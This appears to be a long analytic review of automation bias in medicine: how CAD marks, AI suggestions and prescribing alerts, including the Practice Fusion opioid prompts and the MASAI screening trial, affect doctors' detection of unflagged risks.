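Zheng and colleagues (2001) varied the accuracy of computer marks on mammograms in *Soft-Copy Mammographic Readings with Different Computer-assisted Detection Cuing Environments*. Seven radiologists read 209 images five times, once without marks and four times with them. The computer marked either 90 or 50 percent of the lesions, with either 0.5 or 2 false marks per image. The most accurate marks improved the radiologists' performance. As the computer marked fewer lesions and made more false marks, radiologists missed more lesions in unmarked areas.

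Trust alone would not readily predict this, because radiologists who see many false marks should lose trust in the system and search the unmarked areas more carefully. If they miss more there instead, the false marks are probably taking time or attention away from the rest of the image. Kunar and colleagues found something similar among volunteers looking for any of eight masses, but not among those looking for one familiar cancer. The experiment by Zheng and colleagues is good evidence that poor marks can draw attention away from other lesions, but those lesions were all of types the system was designed to detect, unlike Mrs. Hale's rib.

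Newer experiments with AI that flags a single condition have concentrated on that condition. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI that marks aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without the AI, but only 7 of 30 when it had placed a false mark. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable with or without the false mark. The ratings covered only suspected aneurysms, so they can't show whether a false mark made anyone overlook a tumour on the same scan. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* again used chest radiographs, but it had only three readers and its main analysis covered only correct marks.

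An updated version of the chest experiment would be simple to design. Every radiograph would contain a nodule and a second abnormality that the AI does not check for. For each image, half of the radiologists would see a mark on the nodule and half would see no mark, but both groups would see that the AI was on. Because the nodule would always be present, any difference in how often the groups reported the second abnormality would be due to the mark, including any effect of the mark helping radiologists find the nodule.

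### Wrong advice about what is already in view

Experienced readers are easier to mislead when the AI gives an opinion on the whole case. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied suggested BI-RADS categories, the standard ratings of how suspicious a mammogram is. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

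| Experience | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These gaps of 37 to 60 points overstate the harm from wrong advice, because they compare accuracy after wrong advice with accuracy after right advice. If a group would have rated 65 percent of the mammograms correctly alone, part of its gap would come from right advice raising its accuracy and the rest from wrong advice lowering it. But even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time after a wrong suggestion, and it is hard to believe that they would have done so badly alone.

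That seems to conflict with the mammogram and aneurysm experiments, in which experienced readers coped well with false marks. The form of the advice may explain the difference. A mark shows readers where to look but leaves them to judge what is there, a skill that improves with experience. A suggested category already includes that judgment. When a mark is missing, experts have no particular spot to apply their skill to, which may be why 14 years of practice helped the readers in the experiment by Taib and colleagues so little.

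In other experiments, experience reduced the effect of wrong advice but did not reliably remove it. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists chose the right next step for the patient in 84.0 percent of cases with correct risk estimates and 67.3 percent with wrong ones. Early-stage trainees accounted for most of the drop. The accuracy of the trainees' BI-RADS ratings also fell by 10.7 points, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.06). AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that senior radiologists made biased decisions in about one in six cases with manipulated advice, even when a heat map showed which parts of the image had influenced the AI.

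In pathology, Rosbach and colleagues studied answers on a continuous scale, which can show people moving part of the way towards advice. AI improved the 28 experts' tumour-cell estimates overall, although about 7 percent switched from right to wrong between the estimate made alone and the later one made with AI. The researchers also looked for anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to a number one has been shown. A common measure of it is the weight of advice:

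weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI estimate − first estimate)

The weight an expert gives to advice is how far they move from their first estimate towards it, as a share of the gap between the two. An expert who first says 40 percent, sees 60 percent from the AI and settles on 50 percent has a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means the expert ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved about 30 percent of the way towards advice on average, and a study in which GPs assessing cancer risk with AI moved 54 percent of the way.

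This ratio is undefined when the expert and the AI agree, so the researchers instead fitted a model that treats the final estimate as a weighted average of the expert's first estimate and the AI's. The two had nearly equal influence. The AI's influence grew under time pressure, but the expert's estimate still counted slightly more. Experts relied on the AI less if they had more experience or more confidence in their unaided estimates, and more if they felt more confident while using it.

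Equal weights are not necessarily a bias, because averaging the two estimates is sensible if the AI's is as accurate as the expert's and makes different mistakes. The experiment also had no group that made both estimates unaided, so some of the apparent anchoring, and some of the switches from right to wrong, could be due to ordinary variation in people's estimates from one occasion to the next. For example, an expert might estimate 40 percent when the true figure is 60, then estimate 55 two weeks later, both times without help. If an accurate AI had estimated 60, the formula would give a weight of 0.75, although the expert never saw the advice.

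### Matching the studies to the three questions

The experiments with wrong advice test compliance, so they don't answer any of the three questions about risks that a system does not flag. The other experiments differ in which effect they can isolate.

| Study | Comparison | Question it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Taib and colleagues | Cancers missed by the AI, read with and without it | Reliance on silence, possibly mixed with crowding-out |
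| Alberdi and colleagues (2004) | Cancers wrongly marked or unmarked by CAD, read by separate groups | Reliance on silence, possibly mixed with crowding-out |
| Gommers and colleagues | All examinations, with and without AI | Net effect only |
| Berbaum and Caldwell | Other abnormalities beside a marked nodule, and beside an unmarked one in earlier studies | Crowding-out by a correct mark |
| Zheng and colleagues | Unmarked lesions, with more and less accurate marks | Crowding-out by false marks |

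None of these comparisons tests whether marks on one patient's images make a reader less careful with the next patient's. Zheng and colleagues' data might allow a first test. If false marks fell at random, about 28 of the 209 images would have had none even at the higher rate of two per image. Researchers could compare how well the radiologists read those images when the rest of the set carried many false marks and when it carried few. Only some of the 28 would contain an unmarked lesion, so the comparison could detect a large effect but not a modest one.

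## Prescribing alerts in routine care

In a laboratory, the researcher decides which risks a system flags, but in a hospital this depends on the software, the settings the hospital has chosen and whether every rule still works. A doctor cannot see any of these on the order screen.

### How much hospital software leaves unflagged

US hospitals can measure the gaps by entering dangerous orders for invented patients into their live systems. The Leapfrog Group, which publishes hospital safety ratings, runs the test, and *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) describes it. The hospital admits the invented patients to its record system, with diagnoses and laboratory results. A clinician then enters the test orders and notes every warning or block that appears. Almost all the orders come from real cases in which a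 drug injured or killed someone. The score is the share of dangerous orders that produce a correct warning or block. The test also includes safe orders, and it disqualifies hospitals that report too many alerts on them.

Between 2009 and 2018, the average score rose from 53.9 to 65.6 percent. The average reached 85.6 percent on basic checks, such as allergies and drug interactions, but only 46.1 percent on advanced checks, which need more information about the patient. Mrs. Hale's gabapentin order belongs in the advanced group because the software has to compare the dose with her kidney results. Hospitals take the test voluntarily, and Classen and colleagues suspect that participating hospitals care more about safety than the rest, so the national figures may be worse.

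The share of hospitals meeting Leapfrog's standard rose from 66 percent in 2018 to 90 percent in 2025, according to the trade publication TechTarget. The standard requires prescribers to enter at least 85 percent of inpatient drug orders by computer, but the software needs to flag only 60 percent of the test's common, serious errors (Leapfrog Group, *Factsheet*, 2026). A hospital can therefore pass even if its software misses 40 percent of those errors.

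The test's pass mark of 60 percent is not comparable with the 41 percent at which alerts broke even in the simulated-prescribing experiment. The break-even point refers to all the dangerous orders that doctors write, while the test contains a selection of serious errors that experts thought software should catch. A hospital that scores 60 percent may therefore flag a much smaller share of the errors on its wards.

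Most of the gaps come from how hospitals set up the software. Co, Strasberg and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product*, tested one commercial drug database with every alert switched on, then looked at the scores of 358 hospitals that used it between 2017 and 2019.

| Type of dangerous order | Every alert switched on | Average hospital, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
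| Drug allergy | 100% | 96.6% |
| Wrong route, such as injection into the wrong place | 50% | 95.3% |
| Excessive single dose | 100% | 80.6% |
| Drug interaction | 100% | 78.0% |
| Duplicate treatment | 100% | 75.0% |
| Drug unsuitable for the patient's diagnosis | 100% | 36.1% |
| Drug unsuitable for the patient's age | 100% | 22% |
| Overall | 94% | 65.7% |

The comparison leaves out orders like Mrs. Hale's, because the researchers could not test checks against laboratory results outside a hospital.

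Hospitals can switch off a type of alert or raise the threshold for showing it, often to interrupt doctors less. They can also protect patients without alerts, as the second row of the table shows. Many hospitals remove dangerous routes of administration from the order menu so that doctors cannot choose them.

The brand of record system explained only about 0.1 percent of the variation in scores. Co and colleagues also cite preliminary results from 2024 for two hospital groups, each of which used a single record system and drug database. Scores ranged from 69 to 93 percent across the 17 hospitals in one group, and from 26 to 89 percent across the 16 in the other. A doctor who moved from the highest-scoring hospital in the second group to the lowest-scoring one might see the same screens but get warnings about 26 percent of the test errors instead of 89 percent. If she had learned at the first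 hospital that no alert usually means no problem, that assumption would be much less reliable at the second.

Hospitals with higher scores seem to have fewer preventable drug injuries. Co and colleagues cite a study in which each 5-point increase in score went with a 43 percent lower rate of these injuries. At that rate, the rise in average scores between 2009 and 2018 would have prevented nearly three-quarters of them. The association is suspiciously strong, and it may partly reflect other things that high-scoring hospitals probably do well.

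### Alerts that stop without anyone noticing

A hospital can also lose an alert by accident. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) describes a case at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. A rule reminded doctors to order thyroid tests for patients on long-term amiodarone, a heart drug that can damage the thyroid. In 2009 the hospital changed its internal code for amiodarone but did not update the rule. The rule then missed patients who started the drug under the new code, and nobody noticed until 2013.

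This shows that doctors can fail to notice for years that an alert has disappeared, but not that they were relying on it. They may have been ordering the tests from memory, or ignoring the reminder even when it worked. In either case, its disappearance would have changed little. They were relying on the absence of an alert only if they had stopped thinking about thyroid tests because they expected the software to remind them.

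Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by comparing the rate of thyroid testing before the reminder existed, while it worked, and after it failed. Suppose doctors tested 60 percent of these patients before the reminder and 80 percent while it worked. If testing fell back to 60 percent after the fault, patients lost the benefit of the reminder but were no worse off than if the hospital had never introduced it. If testing fell to 45 percent, 15 points below the original rate, that would suggest doctors had come to treat the absence of a reminder as a sign that no test was needed. Researchers would also need a comparison over the same years, such as a hospital whose reminder kept working, because changes in staff and guidelines could also affect testing.

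### How doctors respond to the alerts they see

Published override rates can be high enough to make doctors look reckless. At Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center, a 400-bed hospital in Baltimore, about a quarter of medication orders triggered at least one alert between August 2013 and January 2014. Staff overrode the alerts on 94.7 percent of those orders (Knight, Maygers and colleagues, 2019, *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*). In comparison, the students in the prescribing simulation overrode about one correct alert in 12.

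Much of the difference comes from what the hospital counted as an override and what its alerts were about. Staff could either erase the new order or override the alert, so doctors who kept the new drug but ordered extra monitoring, or stopped the other drug in an interaction, were counted as overriding it. The system also warned of a duplicate order whenever someone ordered a drug that the patient had received in the past 24 hours, even if doctors routinely reorder that drug more than once a day. A high override rate is therefore good evidence that a hospital shows many unhelpful alerts, but it doesn't reliably show that doctors ignore dangerous ones.

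Alert fatigue could arise because doctors receive too many alerts at once to consider each one properly (overload), or because they stop responding to an alert they have seen many times (desensitisation). *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested both explanations among 112 primary care clinicians. Clinicians were less likely to accept a reminder when they received more of them in the same visit, and when more of them were repeats for the same patient. However, their response to a newly introduced alert did not decline over time. This favours overload, although clinicians may also have learned that repeated reminders were not worth reading.

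Overload and desensitisation affect attention to unflagged risks differently. An overloaded doctor has less attention for everything, including Mrs. Hale's gabapentin, whereas a desensitised doctor closes alerts by reflex in almost no time, so they shouldn't distract him much from the rest of the chart.

In January 2014, the Baltimore hospital stopped showing drug interaction alerts of intermediate severity and kept only the severe ones. It hoped that doctors would pay more attention to the remaining alerts, including those about allergies and duplicates. Knight and colleagues compared the five months before the change with the five months after.

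| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Orders that triggered any alert | 25.6% | 16.0% |
| Orders erased, of those with any alert | 5.3% (3,249 of 61,923) | 7.4% (2,884 of 39,254) |
| Interaction alerts accepted | 2.1% (398 of 19,217) | 3.9% (175 of 4,461) |
| Duplicate alerts accepted | 7.7% (1,429 of 18,544) | 7.7% (1,799 of 23,290) |
| Allergy alerts accepted | 21.4% (486 of 2,274) | 17.9% (394 of 2,199) |

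The last three rows include only orders with a single alert, because a doctor who erased an order with several alerts might have been responding to any of them.

The acceptance rate for interaction alerts nearly doubled, from 2.1 to 3.9 percent, but this could have happened without any change in how doctors behaved. Suppose they had always accepted 3.9 percent of severe alerts, and the number of severe alerts did not change. The other 14,756 alerts in the earlier period would then have been intermediate ones, of which doctors accepted 223, or 1.5 percent. Removing these would account for the whole increase. The overall acceptance rate also rose only because there were fewer alerts. Staff erased 365 fewer orders than before, although they placed slightly more orders.

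The other types of alert are a better test, because the hospital did not change its rules for them. Doctors accepted the same share of duplicate alerts as before and a smaller share of allergy alerts. Fewer interruptions did not make them noticeably more responsive, which is some evidence against overload being the main problem. But one in six orders still triggered an alert, which may have been too many for doctors to notice an improvement. There was also no comparison hospital, and the trainees had more experience in the second period, because new doctors in US training programmes start in the summer.

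The change also stopped the software from flagging thousands of interactions. Knight and colleagues counted only the alerts that staff saw, so we cannot tell from their figures whether doctors ordered more of these combinations once the warnings stopped. The hospital could have found out by having the software keep checking for intermediate interactions and record them without showing an alert.

### Practice Fusion's opioid prompts

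The largest natural experiment on prescribing prompts came from a fraud involving Practice Fusion, which sold a widely used electronic record system to US doctors' offices. In 2016 the drug company Purdue Pharma agreed to pay it about $1 million to add prompts designed to increase sales of Purdue's slow-release opioids. The prompts ran from July 2016 until spring 2019 and appeared more than 230 million times. Doctors did not know a drug company had paid for them.

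According to Li and Zhou (2025), in *The Impact of Manipulated CDS Algorithm on Opioid Prescribing Decision*, the software first prompted the doctor to record a pain score, then opened a questionnaire about the patient's pain. It showed a menu of treatments if the patient scored four or higher twice within four months or the doctor diagnosed chronic pain. The menu always included opioid therapy, even for mild or short-lived pain that other drugs could treat. In an earlier draft, *Can AI Distort Human Capital?* (2024), Li and Zhou called the software AI, although it followed fixed rules.

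Li and Zhou compared 5,401 physicians who had adopted Practice Fusion by 2015 with about 52,000 physicians in the same areas and specialties who used other record systems. They counted each physician's annual prescription claims under Medicare, the US public insurance programme that mainly covers older people. Because opioid prescribing was falling across the country, they compared the change in one group with the change in the other (a difference-in-differences design).

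| Long-acting opioid claims per physician per year | 2013–15, before the prompts | 2016–18, prompts active | 2019–21, mostly after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice Fusion users | 16.2 | 13.7 | 9.5 |
| Users of other systems | 17.5 | 13.9 | 8.7 |
| Difference | −1.3 | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| Change in the difference since 2013–15 | | +1.1 | +2.1 |

Practice Fusion users cut their prescribing less than other physicians did. After adjusting for patients' characteristics, lasting differences between physicians and local trends, Li and Zhou estimate that users had 5.9 percent more long-acting opioid claims while the prompts were active than they otherwise would have. The effect was modest, at about 0.8 extra claims per physician per year. In 2019–21, the estimate was 11.6 percent.

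The average effect was larger after the prompts ended because the 2016–18 average includes early years when the gap between the groups was still small. The yearly estimates show that the gap grew while the prompts were active and then stayed roughly level. Li and Zhou conclude that repeated prompts changed physicians' habits. Their model attributes about 54 percent of the effect in 2016–18 to habit and the rest to the immediate influence of the prompts. That split is less certain than the overall effect because it assumes that any growth in the effect over time came from habit, when physicians might also have become more willing to follow the prompts.

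Several checks support the main result. Practice Fusion users did not prescribe more short-acting opioids, antibiotics or antipsychotics than expected, so the increase was not part of a general rise in their prescribing. Physicians who moved to another city or changed employer after 2019 showed increases of a similar size, although they would have had many new patients. This is evidence against the explanation that the effect lasted because addicted patients kept asking for more opioids. The number of patients who received long-acting opioids also rose, while the amount per patient did not.

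The main weakness is the assumption that the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the prompts. Li and Zhou had only three years of earlier data to check this. They measured the largest year-to-year divergence between the groups before the prompts, then tested whether the effect would hold if divergences unrelated to the prompts continued afterwards. The effect remained statistically significant when these later divergences were up to three-quarters as large as the earlier one. When they were equally large, it was significant only by a looser standard. The effect is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain.

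Physicians who had rarely prescribed long-acting opioids seem to have been the most susceptible. The estimated effect in 2016–18 was about 18 percent for those with no such claims in 2015 and close to zero for those with about three. Some of this difference may be due to chance, since physicians who prescribe unusually often in one year tend to prescribe less in the next, whatever software they use. The lasting effect was smaller in states where more people had searched online for Practice Fusion around the time of its $145 million settlement in 2020. Physicians who learned about the scheme may have corrected their prescribing, although the search data cannot show which physicians knew.

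Practice Fusion is therefore good evidence that doctors follow bad advice, even over several years and when the risks are well known. But it is little evidence of whether they overlook risks that software does not flag, because the physicians were acting on prompts that appeared on the screen. Li and Zhou suggest that long-acting opioids may have "crowded out" other prescriptions, because the estimates for other drugs were slightly negative. By this they mean that physicians chose one drug instead of another, not that the prompts distracted them from a second danger. To test for distraction, researchers would have to check the same visits for unrelated mistakes, such as a kidney dosing error, and compare how often physicians made them with and without the prompt.

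### When an alert for one patient affects another

A ward has a limited number of nurses and doctors, so an alert that brings them to one bed may keep them from another. Mann (2023), in *Negative Spillover*, argues that this could harm patients and also make trials of alerts look better than they should. The problem arises when four conditions hold:

- Patients with and without the alert share the same staff or equipment.
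- That resource is scarce.
- The alert changes how staff use it.
- Having less of it worsens the outcome that the trial measures.

Suppose 20 percent of patients on a ward die when no alert system is in use. Researchers then give half the patients a new alert. Staff spend more time with them, and their mortality falls to 18 percent. The other patients get less time, and theirs rises to 22 percent. The trial would report that the alert cut mortality by 4 percentage points, although the average across the ward is still 20 percent. More generally, if the alert lowers mortality by *b* points in one group and raises it by *h* points in the other, then:

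- effect that the trial reports = *b* + *h*
- average benefit across two equal groups = (*b* − *h*) / 2

Mann cites a trial in intensive care in which all patients had the usual system for detecting sepsis and some also had alerts from a machine-learning system. Mortality was more than 50 percent lower in the group with the extra alerts. Clinicians are often short of time in intensive care, so some of this difference could have come from worse care for the comparison group. Mann does not claim that it did. The alerts could also improve care for the comparison group, because staff may have more time for other patients if early treatment keeps some from becoming severely ill.

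Researchers can look for such harm by comparing the patients without alerts to similar patients treated before the trial. Mann makes a similar comparison for a trial of inducing labour at 39 weeks. The investigators had expected 3.5 percent of births in the comparison group to involve serious complications, but the figure during the trial was 5.4 percent. Staff may have had less time for this group because induced patients spent longer in the delivery unit, or the original estimate may have been too low.

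A trial can avoid the problem by assigning whole hospitals to use the alert or not, so that patients with and without it do not share staff. Researchers could also adjust the new system until it produces as many alarms per patient as the old one, although they would then be testing a different version from the one the manufacturer intended.

Mann argues that alerts take time and resources from other patients. An alert system might also lead staff to assume that patients without an alert are well, and so to be less careful with them. Extra staff would help with a shortage of time but not with this false reassurance.

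### Cases without alerts in a Chilean trial

Alé-Chilet, Atal and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Experts*, measured what happened to cases without alerts, though the decisions were about insurance. Doctors at a Chilean insurer's clinics decide whether each patient's injury or illness is related to work. If it is, the insurer covers it in full. In November 2019, the insurer introduced a pop-up in 25 randomly chosen clinics out of its 82. When a doctor entered a diagnosis that the insurer had rarely covered, the pop-up warned that it had "a high probability of being ineligible for coverage". The other clinics got the pop-up in February 2020.

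The researchers expected that doctors might "infer that the absence of an alert is a message in itself". If so, doctors with the system should have approved more cases without a pop-up. The panel reviewing their decisions should also have overturned more of those decisions, because nearly all its corrections reversed approvals.

Both figures moved in that direction, but the changes could be due to chance. For diagnoses without alerts, approvals rose by 1.1 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval roughly −2.6 to 4.8), and the share of decisions that the panel corrected rose by 0.9 points (roughly −0.3 to 2.1). Alé-Chilet and colleagues report finding no spillover. But the panel normally corrected only about 3 percent of decisions, so the data are compatible with anything from a slight fall in errors to an increase of two-thirds.

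These figures cover diagnoses that the insurer had approved between 5 and 90 percent of the time, where doctors had a real decision to make. Across all diagnoses, the estimated change in approvals without an alert was almost exactly zero and much more precise. This offers limited reassurance, because doctors approved most of the additional cases almost automatically, so an alert system could have changed little.

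The trial also illustrates the bias that Mann describes. Its headline result, that alerts reduced approvals by 3.9 points, is the difference between the changes for diagnoses with and without alerts in the clinics that had the system. Approvals fell by 2.8 points for diagnoses with alerts and rose by 1.1 points for those without. If the system caused that rise, the 3.9-point figure includes a harm as part of the benefit.

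Even a clear rise would not have shown whether prescribers were relying on the absence of an alert or were distracted by pop-ups on other patients' cases, because no clinic had the system on without pop-ups.

### Data that would reveal unflagged risks

Hospitals seldom record prescribing errors that the alert system does not flag and nobody catches. If too high a dose of gabapentin makes a patient with an infection drowsy and confused, her doctors may blame the infection, and the dosing error will not appear in her chart. Incident reports include only the errors that someone noticed, so a ward that checks its prescriptions carefully may report more errors than a careless one and appear less safe.

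Independent chart review would give a better count of prescribing errors. Pharmacists who cannot see which alerts appeared would check a random sample of charts for every kind of error, including those the software does not screen for. This is slow, and reviewers miss things too, but they should miss about as many in charts with alerts as in charts without them. For an error with a clear definition, such as too high a dose for a patient's kidney function, the hospital could also write a rule that records how often doctors make the mistake without showing them a new alert.

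Counting errors does not by itself show whether alerts affect how many occur. Introducing a system to hospitals in random order lets researchers compare hospitals that have it with those still waiting, over the same months. If reviewers found more kidney dosing errors in the hospitals with a new interaction checker, the checker would probably be making doctors less careful about doses. The difference would measure the combined effect of doctors treating the absence of an alert as a sign of safety and alerts drawing their attention away from other risks.

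To isolate crowding-out, a hospital could switch off one type of alert at random and leave the others on. Doing this with the warfarin alert in Mrs. Hale's case would be unethical, but the intermediate interaction alerts that the Baltimore hospital removed would be a better choice, since doctors accepted so few of them. The software would show the alert for a random half of the orders that met its criteria, and for the rest it would only record that the criteria were met. Reviewers would compare how often patients in each group had a kidney dosing error. Random assignment would make the groups otherwise similar, which would avoid the problem that flagged patients are usually sicker.

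The study would have to be large, but it is possible. Researchers would need about 8,100 orders in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an increase in dosing errors from 5 to 6 percent. The Baltimore hospital would have produced enough orders for both groups in roughly six months, if about 14,800 of its alerts in the five months before the change were intermediate ones. The study would take longer than that, because one patient may account for several orders.

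With one more step, the same trial could test whether alerts for some patients affect the care of others. The hospital would show alerts for all eligible patients on some wards, for half of them on others and for none on the rest. Reviewers would then compare patients without alerts on the half-alert wards with patients on the no-alert wards. The two groups would differ only in that the first group's doctors had seen alerts for other patients. If the first group's charts contained more errors, the alerts would be drawing doctors' attention away from patients without alerts and towards those with them.

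Measuring how much doctors rely on the absence of an alert requires a comparison with doctors who have no system at all, so switching off alerts is not enough. Turning off the whole system for a few months would not provide that comparison either, because doctors may keep the habits they formed while using it, as Practice Fusion's users seem to have done. Hospitals can best collect the comparison data before they install their first system, but most US hospitals already have one. They can still collect such data for a new type of alert if, before switching it on, they count both the errors it is meant to catch and other errors.

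## Computer and AI marks in large screening programmes

Many cancers missed in breast screening are discovered later, when they cause symptoms and cancer registries record the diagnosis, whereas most prescribing errors missed at the time are never discovered. Researchers can therefore compare the extra cancers that radiologists find where a computer makes a mark with the extra cancers they miss where it makes none. Ordinary screening is also a fairer test of the net effect than the experiment by Taib and colleagues, which included an unusually large share of AI errors.

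### Computer-aided detection in US practice

The US Food and Drug Administration approved computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammography in 1998, and Medicare began paying more for its use in 2002. By 2008, radiologists used CAD for 74 percent of screening mammograms in the Medicare population, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015).

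The first large study of CAD in everyday practice, led by Joshua Fenton, covered 429,345 mammograms taken at 43 facilities between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the facilities introduced CAD during that time. NIH's *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007) reports that with CAD, radiologists recalled 32 percent more women for further tests and 20 percent more women had a biopsy, but CAD had no clear effect on the early detection of cancer. For every cancer it marked, CAD made about 2,000 false marks.

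The rise in recalls suggests that radiologists were acting on the marks, so the lack of benefit wasn't simply due to marks being ignored. The marks may have pointed mostly to harmless tissue and to cancers that radiologists would have found anyway. Or radiologists may have found more of the marked cancers and fewer of the unmarked ones. A study that counts only the total number of cancers found can't distinguish between these explanations.

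Fenton's results came from the early years of CAD, when radiologists were still learning to use it. A follow-up, Fenton, Abraham and colleagues (2011), *Effectiveness of Computer-Aided Detection in Community Mammography Practice*, covered 1.6 million mammograms. It again found more false alarms with CAD, and similar sensitivity for invasive cancer with or without it, according to Yee (2011), *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows*.

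Some studies were more favourable to CAD. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* describes one by Gromet, in which CAD raised the sensitivity of a single reader and only slightly increased recalls. Lehman and colleagues list Gromet's study among those that used earlier mammograms as the comparison, so other changes over time could have contributed to the results.

Other favourable results came from before-and-after designs, in which radiologists judged each mammogram without CAD and then with it. If they searched less carefully the first time because they knew that CAD would follow, they might miss cancers they would have found in an ordinary unaided reading. Finding those cancers with CAD would then look like a gain.

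### The same radiologists with and without CAD

Lehman and colleagues studied 625,625 digital mammograms that 271 radiologists read between 2003 and 2009, about four-fifths of them with CAD. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms with or without CAD. Sensitivity was 85.3 percent with it and 87.3 percent without, a difference that could be due to chance. Recalls were no more frequent with CAD, so radiologists may have learned to dismiss its false marks since Fenton's first study.

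The totals were equal, but the kinds of cancer differed. With CAD, radiologists found more ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), at 1.2 cases per 1,000 mammograms compared with 0.9 without CAD. DCIS consists of abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts, and it may never become dangerous. Radiologists using CAD also found slightly fewer invasive cancers (2.9 per 1,000 compared with 3.0), though that difference could easily be due to chance.

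Radiologists who use CAD may differ in skill from those who don't. Lehman and colleagues therefore looked separately at the 107 radiologists who had worked both with and without CAD, often because only some of the sites where they practised used it. Their sensitivity was 83.3 percent with CAD and 89.6 percent without. The odds that they caught a cancer were about half as high with CAD (odds ratio 0.53, 95 percent confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97).

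This is the most worrying result in the American data, but it depends on few cases. These radiologists read only 45,990 mammograms without CAD. If cancer was as common in those mammograms as in the whole study, they included about 230 cancers, and a gap of 6.3 points amounts to about 15 cancers. The sites with CAD may also have had harder cases. Lehman and colleagues urge caution because this was a subgroup analysis.

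They suggest that radiologists may overlook cancers that CAD fails to mark, and cite a large experiment in which radiologists were less likely to judge a visible lesion abnormal if CAD had not marked it. The screening data can't confirm this because they don't show which cancers CAD marked.

### Different effects on different readers

An average can also hide a gain for some readers and a loss for others. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed a British experiment in which 50 readers judged the same 180 mammograms with and without CAD, in random order. The original researchers had found no significant effect on accuracy.

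Povyakalo and colleagues ranked the readers by how well they told cancers from healthy cases when working without computer-aided detection (CAD), and the 60 cancers by how many readers missed them under the same condition. For the 44 weaker readers, CAD raised sensitivity on the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8). For the six best readers, it lowered sensitivity on the 15 harder cancers by 14.5 points (3.4 to 25.7).

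The gain was about 32 more correct readings out of nearly 2,000, and the loss was about 13 fewer correct readings out of 89. Most readers could therefore benefit slightly on average while a few did much worse.

CAD was also least helpful on the cancers where readers most needed help, correctly marking only 27 percent of the harder ones compared with 82 percent of the easier ones. A skilled reader who came to trust it would be trusting it on the cancers it was most likely to miss.

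The result is a lead for further research more than an established effect. Povyakalo and colleagues decided how to group the readers and cancers after seeing the data. They also picked the six best readers by their unaided results, and some of those readers had probably been lucky and would have done worse in another session, with or without CAD. The researchers think this had little influence, because readers' rankings were not significantly correlated with their sensitivity, but the correlation was close to significant (p = 0.08). When they separated the cancers that CAD had marked correctly from the others, the effect on the best readers was no longer significant in either group, so the loss may not have come from missing marks.

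### Why cancers between rounds matter

A programme's detection rate counts only the cancers that radiologists find. If the AI makes no mark and the radiologist judges the mammogram clear, nobody investigates further, and the rate leaves out any cancer they missed. That cancer may emerge later as an interval cancer, one diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

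AI does not flag many interval cancers. Google's system detected 25 percent of them in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a study of 115,973 British mammograms. Another system, Transpara, correctly classifies about half, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. In a programme that uses AI, the unflagged share should be even larger, because radiologists will already have recalled some of the women whose cancers were flagged. Interval cancers are therefore the best available measure of unflagged misses.

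Interval cancers are still an imperfect measure, because many were not visible at screening. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, had radiologists re-examine the screening mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. Only 37 of the mammograms (31 percent) showed signs of cancer. The other cases are not evidence of whether a reader was careless, and including them makes it harder to detect a change in the number of real misses. Missed slow-growing cancers can also go uncounted if they cause no symptoms before the next round, when radiologists may find them and record them as successes.

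### The MASAI trial in Sweden

The strongest evidence on modern AI comes from the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with the AI system Transpara, which scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. In the AI group, two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one read the rest.

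*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the main result after two years of follow-up. The table also includes detection rates from an earlier MASAI paper, as given in *Augmentation or erosion?*

| Measure | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
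| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Allegretto, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*, presents the interval cancer result as a 12 percent reduction, which overstates its certainty. There were roughly 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, and the data are compatible with anything from 35 percent fewer with AI to 18 percent more. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20 percent, and it did.

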